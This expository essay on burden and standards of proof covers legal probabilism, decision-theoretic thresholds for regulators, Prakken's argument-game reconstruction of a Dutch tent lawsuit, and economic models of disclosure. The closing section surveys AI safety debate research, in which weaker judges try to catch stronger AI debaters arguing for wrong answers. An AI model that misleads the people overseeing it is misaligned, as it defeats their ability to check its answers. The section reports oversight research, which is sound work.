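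Probabilistic standards of proof also differ from those in Carneades when a claim depends on several others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the standard puzzle. A plaintiff has to prove two independent points on the preponderance standard, and each has a probability of 0.7. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below 0.5, so she seems to have proved each part of her case but not the whole. Carneades avoids the puzzle because each point meets its standard, so both premises hold, and the argument built on them can be used with whatever weight the adjudicator gives it.

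In Carneades, a long safety argument can hide a great deal of doubt. If an argument needs ten independent premises to be true, and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35. Each premise could still comfortably meet its standard, and nothing in the definitions would lower the weight of the final argument. An adjudicator who wants to account for the accumulated doubt has to lower the weight herself or set stricter standards for the premises.

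A high probability also seems insufficient in some cases. In one well-known example, a bus runs down a woman, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that one company owns 80 percent of the buses in town. In another, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any given spectator more likely than not got in without paying, but few people think the organizers should win a suit against any spectator they choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of probability reply that the reluctance to rely on statistics is a bias, since eyewitnesses are often unreliable too. Others say that the evidence is suspiciously thin, which should itself lower the probability. This reply works for the buses, where the plaintiff could perhaps have looked for more evidence, but less well for the rodeo, where there is none to find.

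Carneades can represent the objection directly, by treating the incompleteness of the evidence as an exception to the argument from statistics. The parties can then argue about whether a competent investigation would have found more. But the model has no rule for when evidence is too incomplete, so it does not determine whether the objection is good.

In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) disputes a different part of the probabilistic account, the usual description of preponderance as an absolute probability threshold of 0.5. The Carneades definition has no such threshold because it only compares the two sides' best arguments.

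### A threshold from the costs of error

None of this determines how strict a standard should be. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed deriving the answer from the harm done by the two possible mistakes. As Ligertwood explains in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, a jury may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Under Kaplan's proposal, the jury should multiply the harm of each mistake by its probability and choose the verdict with the smaller expected harm.

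The same reasoning applies to a regulator who must decide whether to approve a system. Let p be the probability that the system is safe, B the benefit from approving a safe one, and L the loss from approving an unsafe one. Refusing counts as zero either way. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The expected value of approving is pB − (1 − p)L.
2. Approving is better than refusing if this is positive, so if pB > (1 − p)L.
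3. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, so the regulator should approve only if p > L / (L + B).

If the loss would be 9 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9. If it would be 999 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.999, so the chance that the system is unsafe must be below one in a thousand. A system with a 0.95 probability of being safe meets the first threshold, with an expected gain of half the benefit, but not the second, where the expected loss is 49 times the benefit.

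Kaplan's version replaces L with the harm of convicting an innocent person and B with the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Ligertwood calculates that a jury that thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times worse should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Kaplan's formula therefore offers a reason for the difference between the criminal and civil standards.

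Some Australian courts have come close to this way of thinking. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about alleged adultery, Justice Dixon held that a civil court should consider the gravity of the consequences when deciding whether an allegation has been proved to its reasonable satisfaction. Ligertwood concludes that decision theory may help a civil judge decide how much proof to require, but that it has no bearing on how probable the facts are. This separation is important for regulators too, because a regulator who fears a disaster might count the stakes twice, first by lowering her estimate of p and then by applying a high threshold.

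### What the formula assumes

The formula has only two options and two possible states of the system. It also assumes that a refusal does no harm and brings no benefit, which is rarely true. A refusal does harm if people then go on using an older and more dangerous system. We can correct for this without changing the algebra by defining L as how much worse approval is than refusal if the system is unsafe, and B as how much better it is if the system is safe. But the regulator must then predict what would happen after a refusal, which may be as hard as predicting the system's behaviour.

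She also has to measure lives, money and convenience on a single scale and weigh some people's gains against others' losses. The formula doesn't account for who bears the loss, so a benefit to a company's customers can offset harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

A large enough benefit B can make the threshold very low. If the benefit would be nine times the loss, the regulator should approve anything with more than a one in ten chance of being safe. Ligertwood describes a similar case in criminal law, in which a man without a job or a family is charged with burglary after a series of break-ins. If he is responsible for all of them, acquitting him would do enormous harm, while a jury might regard a wrongful conviction as a small matter. The formula would then allow a conviction on slight evidence. Juries may not reason this way, and judges must also ignore some facts that plainly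 affect how much harm a wrong decision would do, such as whether the defendant in a traffic case has insurance.

It is risky for a regulator to rely on the adversaries' estimates, because a developer has an incentive to exaggerate B and a challenger has an incentive to exaggerate L. Both estimates therefore need their own evidence and counterarguments, and it would be safer to set them for a whole class of systems before any application arrives.

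The notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* raise a further worry about deciding case by case, which is that the calculation might sometimes favour convicting a man whom everyone knows to be innocent. One therefore has to consider how repeated use of the procedure would affect the whole system. A regulator has a similar problem, since each approval affects what later applicants bother to prove. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, objected more broadly that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials. He argued that even if such methods made trials more accurate, they would conflict too much with other important values for courts to use them generally.

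If the probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.9 for approving a system as safe caps the expected share of unsafe approvals at one in ten. The actual share depends on which systems people submit. If every approved system has a 0.99 probability of being safe, for example, about one in a hundred will be unsafe.

### Why the formula cannot supply the probability

L and B describe the consequences of a decision, not whether the system is safe. A regulator who has calculated a threshold of 0.999 knows how sure she needs to be, but she still has to work out how much confidence the evidence justifies, and any error in p directly affects the decision.

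Gunther tries to close part of this gap for criminal trials with an account that gives both the threshold for conviction and the judge's prior credence in guilt, which is how likely the judge should think guilt is before hearing the evidence. The judge must still assess how far the evidence should change that credence, which is usually what the parties dispute.

Carneades does not supply the missing number, because a weight of 0.7 for safety is not a 0.7 probability of safety. Dividing 0.7 by the sum of 0.7 and 0.4 gives 0.64, but that is not a probability of safety either. The result would still be 0.64 if ten independent tests supported the strongest argument for safety, as long as each test weighed less than 0.7 and nobody had combined them.

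A regulator who thinks a wrong approval far worse than a wrong refusal still has a reason to choose a standard with higher α and β and lower γ. But no formula converts a ratio of 999 to 1 into particular values for the three thresholds. She could instead ask both adversaries to argue directly about the probability that the system is unsafe, with the estimate as the disputed statement and its data and method as premises. She could then compare the estimate with L / (L + B), and the challenger would have a specific claim to attack.

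## How the adjudicator reaches and justifies a decision

The adjudicator still has to apply the standard of proof to the arguments and show how she did so. In Prakken's game she does this in the decision phase. By then she has settled who bears the burden of persuasion on each issue. Whoever is ahead when she ends the dialogue wins.

Prakken divides her task into four questions about each argument. She answers each one either by making a move or by saying nothing.

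| Question | Move that expresses an objection | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Does a premise that nobody disputed or attacked hold? | A premise attack | She accepts the premise |
| Would the argument support its conclusion if nothing opposed it? | An undercutter | The argument is internally valid |
| Is there a further objection to it? | A new counterargument | She has none to add |
| Does it survive its internally valid rivals? | Usually a priority argument | The arguments keep the status they already have |

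The second question concerns internal validity, and the fourth concerns dialectical validity. If the plaintiff in the gate dispute had relied on a fortune-teller, her argument would be internally invalid, and the judge could reject it even if the neighbour had no answer to it. The passer-by's testimony is internally valid, but the tracker log may still defeat it.

Unlike the adversaries, the adjudicator may reply to her own moves. Judges often reason this way, for instance when they state what usually holds in such cases and then explain why the present case is an exception.

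If the adjudicator says nothing, an argument that nobody has attacked stands. If a party has attacked the argument and nobody has answered the attack, her silence leaves the attack standing, so the argument is out.

### The last three moves of the contract dispute

When the parties stopped arguing about the 500 euros, the plaintiff was behind on the signature and ahead on the defendant's insanity. The adjudicator then makes three moves:

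- Move 24 is a priority argument. It ranks the plaintiff's comparison with three known signatures (11) above the defendant's comparison with a different one (12). The signed document (7) is then in again, and the plaintiff briefly leads the whole dispute.
- Move 25 is an undercutter against the plaintiff's point that the defendant looked normal (22), on the ground that he could have checked the court's register. The insanity argument (13) is in again, which puts the signed document out and the defendant ahead.
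- Move 26 terminates the dialogue. By making no other objections, the adjudicator accepts all the remaining arguments, including the one based on the court's document about the insanity.

If the adjudicator had ended the dialogue at once, the defendant would also have won, but because of the handwriting. The plaintiff loses the money either way, but he needs to know why he lost in order to appeal. He might hire a handwriting expert to challenge a finding on the signature, but the expert would be no use against a finding about the register.

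The two arguments also differ in how much they explain. Move 25 gives a reason that the plaintiff can dispute, perhaps by showing that the register was closed to the public. The only premise of move 24 is that the plaintiff's evidence convinced the adjudicator. This satisfies the rule that a priority argument needs a premise, but the defendant cannot learn from it what was wrong with her evidence.

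The burden of persuasion can affect whether the adjudicator needs to speak. If the defendant had had to prove that the signature was not hers, the plaintiff could have answered the odd signature by repeating his comparison, and he would then have led on that point without move 24.

### A lawsuit about a tent

In *Formalising ordinary legal disputes*, Prakken (2008) tested the model by reconstructing a real Dutch civil case from the 1970s. He chose a routine case because he thought software for lawyers should be able to handle the average dispute.

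A man named van der Velde offered his large tent on a camp site for sale at 850 guilders, about 380 euros. His friend Nieborg wanted it but could not afford it, and van der Velde let him have it anyway. Nieborg helped to paint van der Velde's house, and his wife did domestic work for Mrs van der Velde. When Nieborg later said that they had now worked off the price, van der Velde angrily replied that he had only lent the tent and wanted it back. Nieborg refused. Van der Velde then came with a group of people, threw Nieborg's son out of the tent and took it away. A few months later he sold it for 850 guilders to a couple named van der Weg, who paid with Mrs van der Weg's domestic work, the kind of arrangement he denied having made with Nieborg.

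Nieborg sued van der Weg for the tent. Under section 2014 of the civil code of the time, a person who possessed a movable object in good faith became its owner, which favoured van der Weg. But an exception applied if an earlier owner had involuntarily lost the object less than three years before. Nieborg therefore had to prove that the tent was his when van der Velde took it and that he had lost it against his will.

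His solicitor tried to derive ownership from little more than the son's presence in the tent, using three legal presumptions:

1. The son was occupying the tent and the family had been using it normally, so Nieborg held it.
2. Under section 590, the law presumes that whoever holds an object possesses it, meaning that he holds it as an owner would.
3. Under section 589, it presumes that a possessor is in good faith.
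4. Under section 2014, it presumes that a possessor in good faith is the owner.

The second step was the weak point, because section 590 made an exception for people who began by holding the object for someone else, as a borrower does. Van der Weg argued that Nieborg had borrowed the tent. He also argued that Nieborg could not use section 2014 to prove past ownership.

The district court initially took van der Weg's side on section 2014 and required Nieborg to prove his ownership without the presumption. *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes* (Prakken, 2007), a longer report on the same case, describes what followed. Nieborg lost in the court of appeal but won in the Dutch Supreme Court, which allowed him to apply section 2014 to the past and divided the burden of proof. Nieborg had to prove only that he had lost the tent involuntarily, while van der Weg had to prove the loan. If the evidence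 about the loan was evenly balanced, Nieborg would win.

### The witnesses and the judgment

Three witnesses described the violent removal of the tent, and van der Weg conceded that it had happened. To prove a loan, he had to show that van der Velde had let Nieborg use the tent free of charge for a limited time. He relied on van der Velde himself, a pub owner; Gjaltema, a cattle trader; and van der Sluis, a plasterer.

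| Witness | Use of the tent | Free of charge | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Velde | He let Nieborg use it | Yes, and Nieborg was grateful | For some time |
| Gjaltema | Nieborg told him so | Nieborg spoke of his gratitude | |
| Van der Sluis | Nieborg told him so | Nieborg was grateful, since he had no money for holidays | For the summer of 1974 |

Nieborg raised five objections:

- The work was payment. It was excessive as a sign of gratitude, and van der Velde had accepted the same kind of work as payment from the van der Wegs.
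- Van der Velde was insincere. He had an interest in the outcome, and he had testified that the Nieborgs could not go on holiday, although they had a ticket for a Rhine cruise in 1974.
- Gjaltema and van der Sluis were insincere too. They said little, and they had told the same story about the holidays.
- Gjaltema had admitted that he did not know, when he helped put up the tent, whether it was on loan.
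- Van der Velde had really been angry about the quality of Nieborg's painting, and not about the claim that the tent was paid for.

The judge found that the three testimonies proved the loan "when considered jointly and in their mutual relations", so van der Weg kept the tent. Van der Velde had an interest in the case, but the judge remarked that witnesses often do and that the law did not bar him from testifying. The other two witnesses also supported him, and Nieborg had called no witnesses to contradict them.

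None of the witnesses had used the Dutch legal term for a loan. Nobody had raised this as an objection, but the judge addressed it anyway, explaining that it was unsurprising given their occupations.

### Why the formal record left Nieborg ahead

Prakken enters the judge's reasoning as a new argument for the loan. Nieborg's five objections to van der Weg's argument apply to the judge's version as well, so the reconstruction repeats them there. The deciding branch then looks like this:

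```
return the tent, which Nieborg owned and lost by force (in)
  why was he the owner? (out)
    the chain of presumptions (in)
      he had the tent on loan (out)
        why a loan? (in)
          three witnesses prove a loan (out)
            the work was payment (out)
              the evidence of free use is stronger (in)
            van der Velde is insincere (out)
              an interest in the case is common (in)
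              others support him, nobody contradicts him (in)
            van der Velde was angry about the painting (out)
              others support him, nobody contradicts him (in)
            Gjaltema and van der Sluis are insincere (in)
            Gjaltema did not know whether it was a loan (in)
```

The last two objections have no answer, and either one is enough to put the judge's argument out. The loan then fails, the chain of presumptions holds, and Nieborg is ahead when the judge terminates the dialogue. In the real case he lost. (Prakken at one point lists the objection about Gjaltema's knowledge among those the judge answered, but his reconstruction contains no answer to it, and neither does the passage he quotes from the judgment.)

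### A flaw, a freedom or an artefact

Prakken calls the judge's reasoning "clearly flawed or at least incomplete". The judge believed van der Velde partly because Gjaltema and van der Sluis supported him, so their honesty mattered. Nieborg had implied throughout that the three men had conspired, in which case their agreement would be very weak evidence.

However, an incomplete judgment can still have the right winner. Prakken thinks that Nieborg had the better solicitor and lost because his evidence was not good enough. The judge also had an easy reply to the point about the holidays. The witnesses had testified only that Nieborg said he could not afford holidays, not that the Nieborgs never took them. The cruise ticket may show that Nieborg had misled the witnesses.

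A second explanation is that Dutch law did not require a civil judge to explain why he believed a witness or to respond to arguments about a witness's credibility. If the judge ignored an objection to a witness, the testimony therefore still stood in law, even though the objection stood in Prakken's tree. On this view, the mismatch shows only that the model has a stricter rule than the court had.

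The result also depends on how Prakken represented the case. The judge never said why the evidence of free use outweighed the argument that the work was payment. Prakken treats a reply to that argument as implicit in the judge's reliance on the evidence, and adds a priority argument. He could have done the same for the last two objections, since a judge who relies on witnesses presumably thinks they are honest and know what they are talking about. The result would then have favoured Van der Weg. Prakken decided against this because the judge had explicitly used the other two witnesses to defend van der Velde's sincerity. That is a sensible reason, but another analyst could have chosen differently.

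Another choice was to put all three witnesses into one move. A successful objection to Gjaltema alone then defeats the whole argument, even though the other two witnesses cover every element of the loan. If each witness had a separate move, the two unanswered objections would leave van der Velde's testimony in place, and van der Weg would win if the judge still preferred that testimony to the argument that the work was payment.

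The objection about Gjaltema's knowledge therefore matters much less than the tree suggests, because he could report what Nieborg had told him whether or not he knew the terms himself. The objection to the honesty of the two supporting witnesses is more serious under either representation, because without their testimony the judge would have had less reason to believe a man with a stake in the outcome. That objection deserved an answer, although the law did not require one.

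### What Prakken learned about the model

Prakken found that the logic could naturally represent nearly every argument in the case, including the presumptions and the dispute about which part of section 2014 took priority. The exception was Nieborg's claim about the painting, which offers a rival explanation of van der Velde's anger and does not fit the logic directly.

The protocol fitted less well. Dutch civil procedure sets few conditions on what the parties' documents must contain, and the order in which they file them does not depend on who is ahead. One party even replied to a statement before the other side had made it, because the two had already discussed the case out of court. Prakken therefore ignored the real order of events and recorded only which statement answered which. Because every reply must have exactly one target, he also had to repeat moves that the parties had made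 once.

He concludes that the model is better suited to analysing disputes than to running them, and thinks the same of the other dialogue models in AI and law. Such models might still regulate face-to-face debates or exchanges between a person and a computer program, such as a tutor. A judge could also use the model privately after the pleadings to lay out the parties' arguments and see what her decision still has to address.

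Anyone who does this has to interpret the documents, and others may disagree with the interpretation. Van der Weg never stated that van der Velde had delivered the tent to him, which his argument legally required, so Prakken supplied the premise. He treated van der Weg's mention of rumours of a loan as a concession that Nieborg's son had occupied the tent. He entered a party's denial as a *why* move, although denying something arguably means claiming the opposite. It was often unclear whether several reasons for a point were meant to support it separately or together, which can decide who is ahead, as the example of the three witnesses shows.

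Prakken accepts that every reconstruction is partly subjective and thinks this does no harm if the analyst makes the choices explicit. Explicit choices are enough for a scholar studying an old case, but in a live dispute the parties should also be able to correct the reconstruction before anyone relies on it. An analyst who misreads an objection could make it look as if the adjudicator had answered it.

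### The duty to give reasons

Nieborg could not tell from the judgment whether the judge had rejected his objection to the two witnesses or overlooked it. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with the same uncertainty in *Case of Hiro Balani v. Spain* (1994). A Japanese watch company asked a Spanish court to cancel Mrs Hiro Balani's trade mark because it resembled the company's name, registered in Japan in 1951. One of her four defences was that she owned another mark, registered in Spain in 1934. The Spanish Supreme Court ruled for the company without mentioning that defence.

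The European court held by eight votes to one that Spain had violated her right to a fair hearing. It explained that courts do not have to answer every argument in detail, but this one was clear, came with evidence and would have defeated the company's claim if it was sound. It therefore needed an express reply, unless one could reasonably read the silence as a rejection. The Spanish government objected that the defence was hopeless because the older mark did not cover watches. The European court declined to consider whether the defence was sound because that was a matter for the Spanish courts. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Lack of reasoning of a tax court regarding the basic claim*, the court applied a similar test in a 2021 case where a Spanish court had ignored a potentially decisive argument about a tax surcharge.

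In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bernhardt*, Bernhardt argued for a looser duty because national courts need considerable flexibility in choosing which arguments to address. He said an international court should criticise them only if they have more or less obviously overlooked something essential, because otherwise it would have to investigate the national law itself.

Nieborg would probably not have won under the majority's test. By relying on Gjaltema and van der Sluis, the judge implicitly rejected the claim that they were lying, whereas nothing in the Spanish judgment implied an answer about the older mark. But an implied rejection gives the loser no reasons. In *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, the European court says the duty to give reasons is meant to prevent arbitrary decisions by letting the parties understand the decision and see that the court has heard them. The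 tent judgment only partly served that purpose.

### What a stricter duty would cost

A stricter rule would require an answer to every live objection, meaning one still "in" when the parties finish. Prakken's tree makes the rule fairly easy to apply. The adjudicator identifies the arguments her decision rests on, lists the live objections to them, and either answers each objection or changes her decision. She can ignore objections to arguments she doesn't need. In the contract dispute, she found for the defendant because of the insanity, so she would have to answer the plaintiff's claim that he could not have known of it. She would not have to rule on the signature, although her finding on it would save time if an appeal court disagreed with her about the insanity.

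An objection should be answered if it would change the outcome were it sound, which is the test the European court used for Mrs Hiro Balani's defence. It would be a mistake to require answers only to objections whose removal would change the winner. In the tent case, removing either of the last two objections leaves the other standing, so Nieborg remains ahead. Neither objection would then need an answer, although together they leave the decision unsupported.

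The tent judge would have had to write only a few more sentences. In a larger dispute the extra work could be considerable, and the parties would control the amount. An objection may take a minute to write and a day to answer, so a party with a weak case could file a hundred and appeal over any the adjudicator missed. The adjudicator could limit this by requiring each objection to identify its target and grounds, and by answering similar objections together. For example, a single reply about the holidays would have covered all three witnesses.

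A strict duty also makes upholding an argument more work than rejecting it. The judge had to overcome five objections to uphold the loan, but could have rejected it on a single sound objection to the combined evidence. An adjudicator who is short of time or staff might therefore favour whichever decision takes less explaining.

A duty to give reasons would not guarantee good ones either. Move 24 answers the defendant's objection by stating that the other side's evidence was convincing, and the priority argument Prakken gives the tent judge has no factual premise. A useful rule would require a ground that the loser could dispute, such as how many signatures matched or who had no reason to lie. Some judgments about witnesses are hard to put into words, and an adjudicator who must always give a reason may invent one after deciding. Even an invented reason gives the loser a specific statement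 to challenge on appeal.

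## Whether an adjudicator who knows less than the parties can rely on them

The judge in the tent case believed van der Weg's three witnesses partly because Nieborg had called none to contradict them. That is a good reason only if Nieborg could have found such witnesses had his story been true. Within the rules of a dialogue, each party says whatever it thinks will help it win. An adjudicator who knows less than the parties has to work out what they would have shown her if the facts had been different, and economists have studied when she can.

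### Why silence can give a party away

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their analysis, the decision-maker can verify the information the parties provide. Milgrom and Roberts found that she may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the issues and what the parties want.

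The reasoning behind this is called the unravelling argument. Suppose a laboratory has tested a manufacturer's pump and given it a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the best and every score equally likely. The manufacturer can show the regulator the laboratory's report or withhold it, but he can't alter it. The regulator knows he has it.

1. A manufacturer with a 5 shows the report, since no other score would look better.
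2. If he shows nothing, the regulator can infer that the score is 4 or less, which averages 2.5. A manufacturer with a 4 therefore gains by showing it.
3. Silence now points to a score of 3 or less, which averages 2, so a manufacturer with a 3 shows his report as well.
4. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a manufacturer with a 2 also speaks up.
5. Only a manufacturer with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, and the regulator can infer his score from his silence.

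The adjudicator learns the report's score in every case without hearing from anybody else, but only because she knows that the report exists, understands its scale and holds the manufacturer's silence against him.

### How an opponent can replace suspicion

Now suppose the regulator is naive, meaning that she believes whatever she can verify and draws no conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition doesn't generally protect such a decision-maker, but can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the simplest case, the manufacturer and a rival both have the test report, the manufacturer wants the regulator to rate the pump as high as possible, and the rival wants her to rate it as low as possible.

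1. Suppose both have finished, and the regulator's rating differs from the one she would give if she had seen everything.
2. Because their interests are opposed, one of them would prefer the fully informed rating.
3. That party can bring it about by handing over the report.
4. It therefore does so, and the mistaken rating does not last.

Suppose the pump scored 3. The rival will correct the regulator if she thinks it scored 4, and the manufacturer will correct her if she thinks it scored 2, so she doesn't need to know in advance what evidence to look for. Prakken's theorem about the two-player game gives conditions under which the winner matches what the arguments support. It assumes that the players have made every relevant argument, and their opposed interests give them a reason to do so.

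The argument depends on both sides having the evidence. If only the manufacturer has the report, the rival cannot carry out the third step, and nobody corrects mistakes that favour the manufacturer. The regulator then has to draw inferences from what the manufacturer leaves out after all. A different problem arises if the manufacturer can forge a 5, because his report then proves nothing and a rival without the original may be unable to expose him.

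Silence is also harder to interpret if the regulator doesn't know whether there is anything to hide. Suppose that only half of all manufacturers have had their pumps tested and that she can't tell which. A manufacturer whose pump scored 1 or 2 can then pass for one who never ran the test. The silent group consists of the untested pumps, which average 3, and the tested pumps that scored 1 or 2. Its average is about 2.6, so a manufacturer with a 2 prefers to stay silent, while one with a 3 prefers to disclose it. The regulator therefore treats a pump that failed badly the same as an untested one. If manufacturers had to register each test before running it, she would know which of the silent ones had tested their pumps.

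In Shin's (1994) *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, an arbitrator can verify what the disputants submit but not what they know, so the unravelling argument fails. Shin still finds equilibria in which the arbitrator can follow a simple rule that depends only on how likely the possible facts were to begin with.

Other models let the parties distort evidence at a cost. In Emons and Fluet (2009), *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, the two parties never both testify. When the evidence strongly favours one party, that party testifies, and when it is close to what the arbiter expected, neither does. So a lack of opposition may be a sign that a submission is right. In real hearings both sides usually testify, perhaps because people honestly disagree about what the evidence shows, which the parties in this model never do.

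*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) treats fabrication as waste, for example when subordinates invent data for a manager instead of doing useful work. It finds that the only way of consulting people that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal is to hear agents with opposed interests in public, one after the other. This supports open hearings over private submissions, at least where the person deciding can work out what each agent stands to gain.

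### What an inconclusive hearing reveals

An adjudicator can investigate the matter herself, which lawyers call the inquisitorial procedure, or rely on the parties' cases, which is the adversarial procedure. Shin (1998) compares the two in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*. In his model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the adjudicator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because it lets her allocate the burden of proof effectively and so learn something from a contest that seems inconclusive.

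In one example, a valve is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and wrongly judging it sound is as bad as wrongly judging it faulty. If it is sound, the plant's operator has a 90 percent chance of finding proof of that. If it is faulty, a group of residents has a 30 percent chance of finding proof. Nobody can forge proof. An arbitrator who investigates by herself has a 60 percent chance of finding the truth, which is the average of the two parties' chances.

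Suppose neither party proves anything. This happens 10 percent of the time when the valve is sound and 70 percent of the time when it is faulty. The probability that the valve is faulty is therefore 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875. The arbitrator should rule against the operator, which amounts to giving the operator the burden of persuasion.

| Procedure | Correct if the valve is sound | Correct if it is faulty | Correct overall |
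|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, burden on the operator | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Adversarial, burden on the residents | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Inquisitorial, with a guess if she finds nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The economic argument for placing the burden of proof on the better informed party is that his failure to prove his case is strong evidence against him. The residents' failure is weak evidence against them, because they would probably have failed even if they were right. The second row shows that Shin's result is not a general defence of adversarial procedure. When the burden is on the less informed party, the arbitrator would do better to investigate independently than to rely on the parties.

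If the operator and the residents each had a 60 percent chance of finding proof, the adversarial procedure would be right 80 percent of the time whoever had the burden of proof, so its advantage in this example comes entirely from their unequal chances. This fits the explanation in Shin's 1996 working paper that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, while the same is not true for the arbitrator. It also fits the school case, where the parents' access to the school district's information was a reason not to give the district the burden.

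But the arbitrator has to know which party is better informed, and roughly by how much. If she wrongly thinks the residents have good access to the plant, she will read too much into their silence. The percentages also depend on how hard each party looks. An operator without the burden has little reason to test the valve, and could honestly say he knows of no fault.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, are less favourable to the adversarial procedure. They find that neither it nor the inquisitorial procedure dominates the other. In their model the parties have better information but show only the pieces that help them most, and the court splits the difference between these extremes. An ideal investigator is neutral and averages her whole sample. Suppose that six readings of a pressure are 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 11. One party shows the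 11 and the other the 4, so the court's estimate is 7.5, while the average of all six readings is 6. If the parties searched more widely, or the readings were less lopsided, the extremes could be the better guide.

Economists also study how the burden of proof affects people's behaviour before any dispute begins. *Preponderance of Evidence* asks which rules give people the strongest reason to avoid negligently harming others when the parties hold the evidence of their behaviour and that evidence is imperfect. It finds that the preponderance standard combined with ordinary rules on admissibility does this best, even if one litigant has better access to the evidence and both may distort it. Leaving aside the cost of litigation, the best allocation of the burden follows from the principle behind the standard. The valve example works in the same way, because an empty record makes a fault more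 likely than not. Demougin and Fluet add that bad equilibria may still arise under these rules. Telling courts in advance who has the burden helps people coordinate on a good equilibrium, but a court that can investigate for itself doesn't need this guidance.

### Choosing the arguments a judge will accept

The economic models include little about the content of arguments. An advocate also has to guess which premises the adjudicator will believe. *Success chances in argument games* (Riveret, Rotolo and colleagues, 2007) adds these guesses to Prakken and Sartor's argument game by giving each premise a probability that the adjudicator will accept it. An argument succeeds if she accepts all its premises and no counterargument to it succeeds.

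In their example, John drove off a mountain road to avoid a cow and wants $1,500 in compensation from its owner, Henry. The loser will also pay trial expenses of $500.

| Argument | Made by | Chance that the judge accepts its premises |
|---|---|---|
| A: the cow was Henry's, and avoiding it caused the accident | John | 0.9 |
| B: John drove negligently | Henry | 0.4 |
| C: the cow suddenly went mad, which was beyond anyone's control | Henry | 0.1 |
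| D: madness arises within the cow, so it is no excuse | John | 0.15 |

John calculates his prospects from the last reply back to his opening argument:

1. C succeeds if the judge accepts it and does not accept D. The chance is 0.1 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.085.
2. B has no answer, so its chance is 0.4.
3. A succeeds if the judge accepts it and both B and C fail. The chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.085) = 0.4941.
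4. The expected gain from suing is 0.4941 × $1,500 − 0.5059 × $500 = $488.20.

John will probably lose, but suing still maximises his expected gain, as it would with any chance of winning above 25 percent. The same method gives the value of a single argument. Without D, his chance would be 0.486, so D is worth about $16 to him. If he had to pay a vet $100 to explain D, he would leave it out, and the judge would hear Henry's excuse without John's reply to it.

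The probabilities describe what the judge will accept, which may differ from what is true. Before a judge who distrusts statistics, a party does better with a mediocre eyewitness than with an excellent statistical study. Riveret and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from how often similar courts have accepted a rule, or from a particular judge's past decisions. The calculation assumes that the premises are independent, but they concede that this may not be so. For example, a judge who thinks John careless may also doubt that he left the road because of the cow.

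*Heuristics in Argumentation*, a second article by Riveret, Prakken and colleagues, lets the parties choose their arguments strategically. In its example, John Prator has bought a flat in Rome for a symbolic 10 euros, and another buyer will pay him 300,000 for it if the tenant, Rex Roll, leaves. Under the example's law, Rex may stay if the flat was a gift or is worth less than 150,000 euros. John argues that the flat was not a gift because he paid for it, and the judge will accept this with probability 0.6. Rex has two replies: that the flat is worth only 120,000 euros (0.7), and that a price of 10 euros makes the sale a gift (0.4).

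John can answer the point about the value by promising to pay the previous owner 210,000 euros and amend the deed. The judge would accept this answer with probability 0.3.

- If he stays silent, his chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108, and his expected gain is 0.108 × 300,000 = 32,400 euros.
- If he makes the promise, the chance that Rex's value argument succeeds falls from 0.7 to 0.49. John's chance of winning rises to 0.6 × 0.51 × 0.6 = 0.1836, but a win is now worth only 90,000 euros to him, so his expected gain is 16,524 euros.

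He therefore says nothing. The judge sees an objection without a reply and may conclude that no reply exists. In the unravelling argument, the manufacturer could show his report for free, but Riveret and colleagues mention that in practice a party often has to pay for laboratory tests or disclose information it would rather keep secret.

The procedure also affects what the judge hears. If each turn could contain only one argument, Rex would raise only the value of the flat, John would give up, and the question of whether the sale was a gift would never come up. Riveret and colleagues propose using game theory in this way to test whether a protocol is fair. Their analysis assumes that both sides know every available argument from the start. A real litigant may hold back an argument because he fears how the other side might answer, or make one because he hasn't thought of the answer.

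### Debates about a hidden text

Researchers in AI safety have tested whether a weaker judge can rely on stronger debaters. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, with a person or a weaker model picking one. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

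In the early experiments, which used reading comprehension, the judge had to answer a question about a long text that only the debaters had read. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer correctly. But Julian Michael and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between strong language models also help weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy further.

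Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage in the reading experiments also weakened once the judge could see the text. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge rather than helping the judge assess it.

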